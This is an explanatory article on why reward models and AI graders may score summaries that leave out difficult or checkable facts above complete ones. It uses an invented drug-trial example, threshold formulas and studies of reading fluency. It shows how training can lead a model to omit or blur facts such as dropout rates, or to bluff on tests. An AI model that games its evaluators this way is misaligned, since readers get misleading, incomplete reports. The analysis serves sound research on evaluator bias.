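# Why learned evaluators may reward omission over thoroughness

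## What learned evaluators are and what it means to reward omission

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares text, usually text written by another model. The two common kinds are reward models, which assign an answer a single number, and AI graders, also called LLM judges, which are ordinary language models instructed to score an answer or choose between two. Developers use these scores to decide which answers a language model should give more often, so a systematic fault in the scores can affect the model's writing. One suspected fault is that learned evaluators give higher scores to work that leaves out difficult or checkable content.

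An invented drug trial shows what that would look like. Researchers assign 400 adults with migraine at random to a new drug or a placebo, 200 to each, for twelve weeks. Among the patients who finish, those on the drug have 2.1 fewer headache days a month than those on placebo. But 62 people (31%) drop out of the drug group, mostly because of nausea, against 18 (9%) on placebo. Here is a full summary:

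> In a 12-week trial of 400 adults with migraine, patients who completed treatment with the drug had 2.1 fewer headache days a month than those who completed placebo. But 31% of the drug group dropped out, mostly because of nausea, against 9% of the placebo group.

The thin summary is the same text without its last sentence. It reads more smoothly, with one finding and no "however". Every word is true, but the summary is misleading. If the people who quit the drug did no better than the placebo group, the benefit averaged over everyone assigned to the drug is about 1.4 days, not 2.1. Uneven dropout is a standard warning sign of bias in a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, says trial reports should give the losses in each group and the reasons for them.

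Real summaries have a related problem, which is overgeneralisation. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. For medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The Claude models tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The researchers coded wording that widened a conclusion and did not count missing facts.

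### How the scores arise and what they do

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and a label for the one that a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another AI. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: a language model with a small extra layer, which takes the prompt and one answer and outputs one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

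P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the thin summary scores 1.5 and the full one 0.5. The predicted probability that a judge picks the thin one is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the judge's actual choice. That loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the thin summary and 1.31 if the judge picked the full one, and training changes the two scores more in the second case.

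Only the gap between the two scores matters here, so adding 100 to both would leave the 73% unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not as an absolute measuring device. The labels also don't record why a judge preferred a summary. A judge who chose the thin one may have liked its flow or its brevity, or may not have cared about nausea. The judge can at least see what the thin summary lacks by comparing it with the full one, whereas the finished reward model scores each answer without seeing another.

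An AI grader can work from a prompt alone. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. The grader must impartially judge two answers and consider their "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It must also ignore their length and order, explain its comparison, and choose A, B or a tie. The list doesn't include completeness, although depth and level of detail are close to it. Other graders use a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular task.

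Developers can use either kind of score to train a model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, an AI grader gives each answer 0 to 4 points on each criterion, and the weighted average of these points forms the largest part of the reward. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar scheme with eight answers per prompt. Its main criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 depending on their severity, and certain faults reduce the score.

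In the drug trial example, weights like these could apply to the criteria "states the benefit" (weight 1.0) and "gives the dropout in each group" (weight 0.6). The full summary earns 1.0 and the thin one 1.0/1.6, about 0.63, so training favours the full one. Without the dropout criterion, both summaries earn full marks, and training no longer favours including the dropout figures.

### Missing content and wrong content

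An *omission* is content that the task called for but the output lacks, like the dropout rates in the thin summary. A *commission error* is content that is false, altered or unsupported, such as a summary's claim that the dropout rate was 13%. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI graders on this distinction by taking clinical notes and either removing a fact or adding or altering one.

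Researchers have studied hallucination far more than omission. For a 2026 blog post, *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter did a quick search of the papers at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. "Hallucination" got 96 hits and "omission" got none. This is probably partly because omissions are harder to check for. A checker can find false statements by splitting the text into claims and looking each one up, but to find an omission, somebody must first decide what the text should have included.

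A *checkable claim* is specific enough that a reader could find it false. "31% of the drug group dropped out" is much easier to check than "the drug was generally well tolerated." In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that vague statements may attract fewer penalties in preference data because they are less falsifiable.

*Precision* is the share of the claims made that are correct, and *recall*, or coverage, is the share of the required content that is present. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, compute both by breaking texts into small facts:

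precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = reference facts covered / all reference facts

Suppose the reference list for the drug trial has five facts: the trial's size and length (counted as one), the benefit, the dropout in each group (two facts), and the nausea. The thin summary makes two claims, both correct, so its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.4. If the full summary contains the 13% slip, four of its five claims are right and it covers four of the five facts, so it scores 0.8 on both measures. The thin summary therefore ranks first if an evaluator checks only precision and last if it checks recall.

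*Perplexity* measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each successive word, so a mean of 1/20 gives a perplexity of 20. "Patients who completed treatment" is easier to predict than "31%", so the dropout sentence probably raises the perplexity of the full summary. The closest human counterpart is *fluency*, how easy a text feels to process.

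### When leaving something out is right

Any summary of the trial report has to leave something out. Nobody misses the names of the hospitals, and Reiter notes that unimportant detail may make a text less useful. An omission is harmful when the missing content would change what the reader concludes or does, which depends on the task. For example, "twelve weeks" is a complete answer to how long the trial ran, but an answer to whether the drug works has to mention the dropout.

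This makes omissions awkward to count. Fox and colleagues concede that a concise clinical note can legitimately leave out facts from the consultation, so their test is stricter than good medical practice. One remedy is to weight the facts, as Jafari and colleagues do. They have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its centrality to the topic, then compute recall as the weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight. Omitting a hospital's name then barely lowers recall.

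But the weights need to reflect how much each detail matters. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, though that comparison also changed the models and the set of items. An evaluator that ignores a deletion may have missed a serious gap or rightly treated the fact as dispensable, so a test of omissions has to establish beforehand which deletions matter.

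### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Evaluators reward omission" could mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

*Omission blindness* means that the evaluator does not detect the gap. A researcher can test for this by deleting the dropout sentence from a complete summary, comparing the scores of the two versions, and repeating this over many such pairs. The usual measure is paired discrimination, which is how often the flawed text scores below the intact version, with ties counted as half, so that 0.5 is chance. If an evaluator reliably marks down altered figures but scores near 0.5 on important deletions, that supports blindness, and Fox and colleagues report this pattern for clinical notes. Equal success on deletions and alterations would count against it. However, even a good paired result can overstate how well an evaluator detects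 omissions in ordinary use, where there is no intact version to compare. Fox and colleagues therefore also compare how often a grader flags a flawed note on its own with how often it flags a perfect one.

*Omission incentive* concerns a writer who is sometimes wrong. If evaluators catch stated errors more often than gaps, a model unsure whether the dropout was 31% or 13% may raise its expected score by not mentioning dropout. The claim gains support if leaving out uncertain facts scores higher than stating them, averaged over many attempts, including wrong ones. It fails if stating them still scores higher at realistic error rates, for instance because the credit for correct detail outweighs the penalties for errors. The incentive could exist even if an evaluator detects every gap, as long as it penalizes gaps less than errors.

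The strongest claim is *omission preference*, meaning that the evaluator scores the thin summary higher even though everything in the full one is correct. This requires paired discrimination clearly below 0.5, since blindness alone would produce about 0.5. If verified full summaries win most of their comparisons, the claim is false for that evaluator and task. If the thin ones win, the evaluator may be penalizing the content of the dropout sentence or favoring short or easy text. Replacing that sentence with a harmless one of equal length and difficulty would help to separate these explanations.

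### The objection from length

Learned evaluators often favor long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the correlation between reward and length from the first uses of human feedback on language models to the present. A preference for length should help the full summary, since the thin one is shorter, so this counts against any simple account in which evaluators reward omission.

A longer answer does not always cover more, though. A writer could pad the thin summary with two paragraphs on how common migraine is and still leave out dropout. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), a study of answers drawn from retrieved documents, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the longest answers in its family but covered no more of the reference content than the 7-billion-parameter one. Jafari and colleagues found something similar on a set of long factual questions, where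 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and reached 44.4% recall, while GPT-4o mini made 5.2 and reached 42.6%.

Evaluators don't simply count words either. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) repeated GPT-4's answers three times over, and the longer versions lost to the originals more often than they won. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects preferences mainly through the amount of information in an answer. An evaluator that favors information should treat the full summary better than one that favors length alone, but it may also reward information the task didn't call for, such as the migraine padding.

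A fair test of whether an evaluator rewards omission varies only whether the required content is present, keeping correctness and, as far as possible, length fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for length bias in a similar way, varying the wordiness of answers to school mathematics problems while keeping their correctness fixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that blanket penalties on length may remove informative content, so correcting length bias can also encourage omission.

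### What different kinds of evidence can settle

With a theoretical model, researchers can prove that leaving out a claim raises the expected score under given penalties, but not that any real grader applies those penalties. Experiments on people are relevant to the labels that reward models learn from, but they don't show how much of a human habit a reward model picks up in training. Controlled tests of evaluators come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can pair texts that differ in only one respect. However, those texts are fixed in advance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on such comparisons is necessary but not sufficient for good training with human feedback. One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that during training the reward model scores only text written by the model being trained, which may be quite unlike the benchmark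 texts. Training experiments do capture that text, but a drop in coverage could also come from a length penalty or some other part of the set-up. Records of real use involve the documents and stakes that people care about. They seldom include a complete answer key, so researchers can miss the same omissions as the grader.

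## Theory: when leaving out a claim raises the expected score

Suppose a language model writing the drug trial summary is unsure of the 31% dropout figure. Whether stating the figure or omitting it scores better on average depends on how likely the figure is to be right, how much the evaluator deducts for errors and omissions, and how often it detects them.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true. The rest of the model describes the evaluator:

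- b is the credit for a claim that the evaluator lets pass, and c is the penalty for one that it flags.
- d_c is the probability that the evaluator flags a false claim. For now, assume that it never flags a true one.
- m is the penalty for a gap that the evaluator notices, and d_o is the probability that it notices.

The evaluator flags the claim only if the claim is false and the evaluator catches the error, which has probability d_c(1 − p). The two options are therefore worth

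stating the claim: b − (b + c) · d_c · (1 − p)

leaving it out: −d_o · m

Stating the claim pays when the first line exceeds the second, which rearranges to

p > 1 − (b + d_o · m) / (d_c(b + c))

Suppose b = 1, c = 4 and m = 4, so that a noticed gap loses as many points as a caught error. These values and the detection rates below are illustrative; later sections cover what researchers have measured. If the evaluator catches 90% of false claims and 10% of gaps, the threshold is 1 − 1.4/4.5, or about 0.69. A writer who is 60% sure of the dropout figure expects −0.8 points from stating it and −0.4 from leaving it out, so leaving it out is better for the score. A writer who is 80% sure expects +0.1 from stating it and should include it.

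If the evaluator also detects 90% of gaps, the threshold falls to 1 − 4.6/4.5, slightly below zero, so stating a figure always raises the expected score. This removes the reason to omit figures, but it overcorrects, because even a figure that is almost certainly wrong now scores slightly better than leaving it out.

### Why difficult and checkable claims go first

The same inequality has a simpler form. The writer should drop a claim when

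d_c(1 − p) > (b + d_o · m) / (b + c)

The left side is the chance that the evaluator flags the claim. With the first set of numbers, the right side is 1.4/5 = 0.28. So the writer's best policy is to leave out any claim with more than a 28% chance of being flagged.

A claim's chance of a flag can reach 28% because the claim is difficult, meaning that p is low, or because it is easy to check, meaning that d_c is high. Both apply to the dropout figure, which has a 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% chance of a flag when the writer is 60% sure of it. If the evaluator catches only 30% of falsehoods for a vague claim such as "the drug was generally well tolerated", the threshold on p is about 0.07, so the writer should include the claim unless it is almost certainly false.

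A writer can also make a claim vaguer instead of leaving it out. Suppose the writer is 85% sure of "31% dropped out" and 95% sure of "some patients stopped treatment early". With the same detection rates, the expected score is about 0.33 points for the exact figure, 0.93 for the vague version and −0.4 for silence, so the exact figure beats silence but loses to the vague version. Even when the writer is certain of both, they only tie, because this evaluator gives the same credit b to each. A precise claim can win only if the evaluator gives extra credit for precision. The model therefore predicts that some checkable content will become vaguer instead of disappearing, which a count of missing topics wouldn't detect.

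### Which omissions harm the reader

Some claims deserve to go. Let v be how much better off the reader is with the true claim than with silence, and h how much worse off with the false claim than with silence. The reader gains on average from the claim when vp > h(1 − p), that is, when

p > h / (v + h)

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for deciding which steps of a model's reasoning belong in its final answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the general idea to Chow, who in 1970 published an optimal rule for declining to answer.

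An omission harms the reader when p lies above the reader's threshold but below the evaluator's. If a false dropout figure hurts the reader as much as a true one helps, the reader's threshold is 0.5. If the evaluator's threshold is 0.69, a writer who is 60% sure of the figure leaves it out, even though the reader would, on balance, want it. A writer who is 40% sure also leaves it out, but that omission doesn't harm the reader.

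The evaluator's threshold can also be lower than the reader's. Suppose the claim is a drug dose, and a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The reader's threshold is then 0.9, but the same evaluator encourages writers to include doses that are only 75% likely to be right. Catching fewer errors makes this worse, since a lower d_c always lowers the evaluator's threshold. A careless evaluator therefore doesn't always produce thin work. An evaluator pushes writers to omit too much when it penalizes errors heavily or fails to notice important omissions.

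That failure is enough to make omission raise the expected score, even if every penalty is set correctly. If b, c and m match the reader's real gains and losses, silence loses the reader 4 points, the same as a false claim, so the reader would want the figure at any p. An evaluator that caught every error and every gap would also have a threshold of zero, so the 0.69 comes entirely from imperfect and uneven detection.

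### What common scoring rules do

Few scoring rules for long answers state b, c and m, and many count claims instead. In the table, S is the number of correct claims in a draft and T is the total number of claims. The example draft has ten claims, nine of them correct, and the evaluator judges every claim correctly.

| Scoring rule | Score | One more claim helps if p exceeds | For the example draft |
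|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | S/T | S/T | 0.90 |
| Smoothed precision | S/(T + 1) | S/(T + 1) | 0.82 |
| Fixed charge per claim | S − 0.6T | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Precision combined with a target of 20 correct claims | 2S/(T + 20) | S/(T + 20) | 0.30 |

Whether an extra claim is worth adding depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a draft makes ten claims, nine of them correct. Under plain precision, adding a claim that is 85% likely to be true lowers the expected score from 0.900 to 9.85/11, or about 0.895. The writer should leave it out, although it is far more likely to be true than false. The probability a claim needs in order to raise the score also increases with the draft's accuracy. If all ten claims were correct, no uncertain claim could help. A writer starting from a blank page gets the highest expected score by making only the claim it is surest of.

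*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to precision as a training reward. An answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect score as an answer with fifty, though getting fifty right is much harder. Precision is nevertheless used in practice. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five systems designed to make models more accurate, and one of them, FLAME, ranks answers to factual questions by S/T.

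Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use S/(T + 1) instead. The extra 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also changes the incentive. The threshold for the example draft drops to 9/11, so adding the claim at 85% now raises the expected score slightly, from 0.818 to 0.821. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this rule gives a higher score to answers with more claims at the same precision. The effect fades as the text grows. For a draft without errors, the threshold is 0.50 after one claim, 0.91 after ten and 0.98 after fifty, so a long, careful answer again gains little from adding uncertain claims. One version of the reward adds a bonus for detail, 0.1 times the logarithm of 1 + S, which lowers the threshold for the example draft from 0.82 to about 0.73.

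A fixed deduction per claim avoids this dependence on the rest of the draft. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives each claim one point if it is correct and subtracts 0.6 whether it is correct or not. A claim with an 85% chance of being correct then adds 0.25 points on average, regardless of the text's length or quality. This is the earlier formula with b = 0.4, c = 0.6, perfect error detection and no penalty for gaps. The deduction is meant to stop padding, since without it a model could raise its score by adding doubtful claims.

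#### All-or-nothing scores

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a single error reduces the reward to zero. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the probability that a text has no errors is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, for twenty claims and 0.95^5, or about 0.77, for five. Cutting the text from twenty claims to five therefore more than doubles the expected score, and adding any uncertain claim lowers it.

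Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models with such a rule, giving 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They report that the number of correct claims stayed nearly constant, although a model maximising this reward alone would be expected to shrink its answers to almost nothing. Their set-up also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting behaviour. An incentive in the reward therefore doesn't reliably predict what training will produce. Their checker looks only for contradictions, so a claim that the documents don't address can pass, which again favours statements that are hard to check.

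#### Recall that only counts facts

The obvious fix is to reward coverage. A common version sets a target of K correct claims and defines recall as S/K, capped at 1. The last row of the table combines recall with precision through their harmonic mean, F1, which simplifies to 2S/(T + K) while S is below K. For the example draft and a target of 20, the threshold is 9/30, or 0.30, so a claim that is more likely false than true can raise the score. Once the draft reaches the target, recall can't rise any further and the threshold rises back to the draft's precision. The rule therefore encourages guessing until the draft has K correct claims, and caution after that.

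The score also treats all facts as interchangeable. Suppose the target for a summary of the drug trial is four facts. A writer can state that the trial lasted twelve weeks, it enrolled 400 adults, all of them had migraine, and half took a placebo. All four claims are safe, and the summary gets full marks for precision and recall without mentioning either the benefit or the dropout. If the writer replaces the last two with the dropout figures for each group, at 85% confidence each, the expected score falls from 1 to 0.925. The writer can therefore expect a higher score by keeping the easy facts and leaving out the difficult ones. Amatya and colleagues call true statements that don't address the prompt "filler", and note that VeriScore, a widely used scoring method, credits them like any other claim.

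Weighting facts by importance, as Jafari and colleagues do, makes this substitution less attractive if the weights are right. They also object to how evaluators choose the target, which is often the median number of claims made by a group of models. If the whole group tends to leave things out, the target is too low. The target can also change with the choice of models. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could shift F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

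### The opposite case: grading that rewards guessing

In the best-known result about grading incentives, the scoring discourages omission. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that declining to answer is never the best choice on tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This holds whatever the model believes about the possible answers, because declining always earns 0, while at least one answer has some chance of earning 1. In the notation above, b = 1, c = 0, m = 0 and d_c = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.

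Kalai and colleagues use the example of SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which a model writes two answers and declines if they disagree. With GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

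This kind of grading is common. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was partial. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting L points for an error and stating the penalty in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

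Guessing and omission are compatible because omissions are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. A test question calls for one thing, so the grader can't overlook a missing answer, which scores no better than a wrong one. A request to summarise a trial doesn't list the facts that belong in the summary, so a missing fact is easier to overlook. The same model might therefore learn to bluff when someone asks for the dropout rate directly and to leave it out of a report. A rubric makes a summary more like a test question. If the rubric includes the criterion "gives the dropout in each group", leaving out the figures is certain to lose the points, and guessing gives a higher expected score as long as wrong figures lose no more points than missing ones.

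Kalai and colleagues have good reason to recommend penalties for errors, but these penalties also increase the incentive to withhold claims. This is the intended effect on a short question, where "I don't know" tells the reader that the model is unsure. When a summary skips the dropout, however, the reader can't tell that anything is missing.

### Where the model fails

The calculation assumes that the writer knows p. Modest errors in p do limited damage. Luo and colleagues show that if the estimate is never off by more than ε, the expected loss on each claim is at most (v + h)ε, or 0.2 points when v = h = 1 and ε = 0.1. Larger uncertainty can favour not answering. *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a mathematical study of learners that must get their knowledge from data, proves that when declining a yes-or-no question earns at least half the credit of a correct answer, a learner that never answers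 wrongly achieves the best possible worst-case result.

It is doubtful that language models, at least small ones, apply such thresholds at all. Moon tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, telling them to answer only if their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. In prompts that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share of declined questions by 0.8 percentage points. Adding the line that permitted the reply "I abstain" had raised that share from 20% to 91%. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon supplied the probability that the answer was correct. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored worse than if they had declined every question.

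This weakens the idea that a model weighs each claim as it writes, but it weakens the case for the incentive less, because training favours higher-scoring answers whatever process produced them. If answers with fewer exact figures score better on average, the model could learn a general habit of avoiding exact figures without ever estimating p. This habit would be cruder than the formula and would probably remove some reliable claims.

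Evaluators also flag true claims, which the model has ruled out so far. Amatya and colleagues note that VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results, treats a true claim without retrieved support the same way as a false one. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, the program was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Let f be the probability that the evaluator flags a true claim. With the illustrative penalties and d_o = 0.1, stating a claim pays when

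p > (d_c − 0.28) / (d_c − f)

For d_c = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.69 with no false alarms to 0.78 with f = 0.1. If f is above 0.28, the threshold exceeds 1, so the writer does better to drop a claim even when it is certainly true. Correct but obscure details probably cause the most false alarms, because a search is less likely to find support for them.

The remaining assumptions concern how claims combine. The basic formula adds up separate scores, whereas a reward model gives one score to the whole text, and a sentence's effect on that score may depend on the surrounding text. Errors are also seldom independent. A writer who has confused two trials will get many figures wrong together, and because errors cluster in this way, a long text is more likely to be error-free than 0.95^20 suggests. The penalty for an omission, m, may also depend on what the evaluator infers from it. If the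 evaluator treated a missing dropout rate as a sign that the rate was bad, as people sometimes do, m would be larger for the facts a writer has most reason to hide.

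## Experiments on people: ease of reading and judgments of truth and coherence

The thin summary of the drug trial avoids the risk of error and is also easier to read. People tend to judge text more favourably when they can read it easily. If the people who label preference data mistake ease of reading for quality, a reward model could learn from them to prefer omission.

Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. It affects many kinds of judgment, including what people like and believe (Wänke and Hansen, 2015, *Relative Processing Fluency*). To study it, researchers keep the content the same and change how easy it is to take in. They can print a statement in stronger contrast, show it to people beforehand, or replace its long words with short ones. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998) found in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* that people judged images prettier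 when the contrast was higher, and liked them more when they stayed on the screen longer.

### Truth

In the classic experiment on belief, reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance.

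The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect. For example, people are more likely to believe that Greenland has about 50,000 inhabitants if they have seen the claim before. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues put the effect of repetition at 0.49 standard deviations. But people may also believe a repeated claim because they remember it, perhaps from a source they trust. Colour gives no such reason for belief, so Reber and Schwarz's result is better evidence that ease of reading itself affects judgments of truth.

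Two answers in a preference comparison normally appear in the same font and colour, so this exact effect can't bias the labels. But a labeller who knows nothing about migraine trials, like a student who has never heard of Osorno, may judge a claim by how easy it is to read.

### Needlessly long words

Answers differ in wording, which Oppenheimer (2006) varied in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. He took excerpts from six personal statements by applicants for graduate study in English and made two altered versions of each. One replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest entry in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, where a suitable one existed, and the other replaced every third such word. Seventy-one Stanford undergraduates each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection)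 to 7 (confident admission), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

Swapping words by rule makes prose clumsy, which could also explain the result, so Oppenheimer tested the reverse by replacing words of nine letters or more in part of a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Clumsy substitution should have lowered the ratings for this version too, but its readers rated the author slightly more intelligent, at 4.80 out of 7 against 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, students rated a personal statement's author at 4.50 when the statement was in Times New Roman and 4.04 when it was in an ornate italic font. Students also rated Descartes as more intelligent when they read the simpler of two translations.

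These four results all point in the same direction, but none meets the usual 0.05 standard for statistical significance. The reported test statistics imply two-sided p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 for each main comparison. The experiments also concern *needless* complexity, and Oppenheimer accepts that a long word may help when it is the most precise one. The dropout sentence in the full summary, by contrast, is harder to read because it contains more information.

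Readers sometimes prefer prose that is harder to read. *academic jibberish*, an essay on scholarly prose, describes a 1988 study by Nell in which undergraduates, librarians and lecturers rated passages for literary merit. All three groups tended to rate passages with longer words and sentences higher.

### Coherence judged in two seconds

Researchers have also used groups of three words to study the feeling that things belong together. MILK, CLOUD and RABBIT are a coherent triad because all three suggest WHITE, whereas DREAM, BALL and BOOK have no shared associate. Several research groups have found that people can tell the two kinds of triad apart better than chance, often before they can name the shared associate.

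Topolinski (2009), in *A fluency-affect intuition model*, explains this ability as a chain of four steps:

1. The first two words partly activate the shared associate in the reader's memory.
2. That activation makes the third word easier to read.
3. The unexpected ease produces a brief, faint good feeling.
4. The reader takes the feeling as a sign that the words belong together.

Some evidence supports the middle steps. In one experiment, participants decided whether all three items in a triad were real words. They responded 57 milliseconds faster to coherent triads, whose words have a shared associate, even though they didn't know that some triads had one. In other experiments, participants liked coherent triads more than incoherent ones.

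Topolinski and Fritz Strack ran eleven experiments that changed ease, good feeling, or both, to test whether they cause the judgments. In the basic task, participants saw a triad for 1.5 seconds, had half a second to choose "interrelated" or "mixed", and then had five seconds to type the shared associate. The researchers discarded the trials in which participants found it, because those judgments might have come from knowing the answer.

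The table gives the share of triads that participants judged coherent in four of the experiments. The effect size is partial eta squared, which is the variation due to the change divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| What the researchers changed | Coherent triads | Incoherent triads | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low contrast | 36% or 25% | 20% or 10% | 0.34 |
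| Third word or a nonword flashed beforehand for 17 milliseconds | 34% or 25% | 20% or 15% | 0.25 |
| Happy or sad face flashed after the triad | 34% or 26% | 20% or 10% | 0.31 |
| Triads of pleasant or unpleasant words | 55% or 23% | 25% or 11% | 0.77 |

In each experiment, the change affected judgments of coherent and incoherent triads alike. A further experiment combined contrast with pleasantness to mislead people. Participants judged 34% of the incoherent triads coherent when the words were pleasant and easy to see, but 24% of the coherent triads when the words were unpleasant and faint. If the same thing happens with whole texts, the sentence about dropout and nausea would have two disadvantages, because it is harder to read and less pleasant than the rest of the summary.

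It is doubtful that these results carry over to labellers judging answers. Coherence here means only that three words are all associated with the same fourth word, and a seriously misleading summary can be full of closely related words. The participants also had two seconds to answer, whereas a labeller can reread an answer. Most of the experiments had only 30 to 35 participants, and some lost up to 30% of their trials because people answered too slowly.

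Later evidence casts doubt on one of the methods. Topolinski and Strack had participants hold a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, and found a large effect on coherence judgments (0.63). The method came from a 1988 study in which people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen this way. In 2016, Wagenmakers and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories had repeated that study and found almost no effect. This is a good reason to put more weight on the contrast experiments, though it doesn't directly refute the coherence result, which came from a different task.

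### Readers who think they have understood

With connected text, a reader also has to judge whether they have understood it. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes growing evidence that people infer what they know rather than sensing it directly. They may base this inference on how easy the text is to process. Rawson and Dunlosky (2002) found that people expected to remember more from texts that were easier to process.

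Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, studied readers who were confident they understood a text but had missed a serious fault in it. In a preliminary study, 24 people read a 1,600-word introduction to a topic in perception, in which a late passage contradicted what the earlier text implied. Ninety-two percent said they were fairly or very certain they understood that passage. In a second preliminary study, the researchers warned readers that some versions of the text were hard to understand, and 95% were still confident. None of them mentioned the contradiction when interviewed afterwards.

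The main experiment made the fault much easier to find. Ninety-four students read three short texts each, two of which ended with adjacent sentences that contradicted each other. In a text about politics, for instance, one sentence described frequent changes in voters' preferences and the next explained why their opinions were stable. The researchers told the students to look for contradictions and gave them a practice text containing two. They counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction but rated their own understanding at 3 or 4 out of 4.

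How often students had the illusion depended on the grammar of the last sentence and the length of the text. In the "given" version, the sentence referred to "this stability", as if the text had already mentioned it. In the "new" version, it presented stability as a new conclusion. For one-paragraph texts, 6% of students had the illusion with the given version and 15% with the new one. When two more paragraphs came first, the figures rose to 23% and 51%.

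Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "this stability" makes readers search for what it refers to, and the search exposes the conflict, but readers simply add new information to what they already have. The researchers propose that readers are confident because they assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar term or a failed search. Unlike fluency, this explanation doesn't require the reader to feel any particular ease.

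It may apply even better to omissions. The thin summary contains no puzzling reference or unfamiliar term, so a reader who assumes nothing is wrong sees no sign otherwise. But Glenberg and colleagues planted contradictions rather than removing information, so their results can't show how often readers miss a gap.

### From ease to omission

People would prefer the thin summary because of its fluency only if removing the dropout sentence makes the summary easier to read, the extra ease improves their opinion of it, and this improvement outweighs whatever credit they would have given for the missing information.

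The second point has the most experimental support, but the experiments mostly measured belief in single statements, opinions of an author, or judgments about sets of three words, rather than ratings of whole reports.

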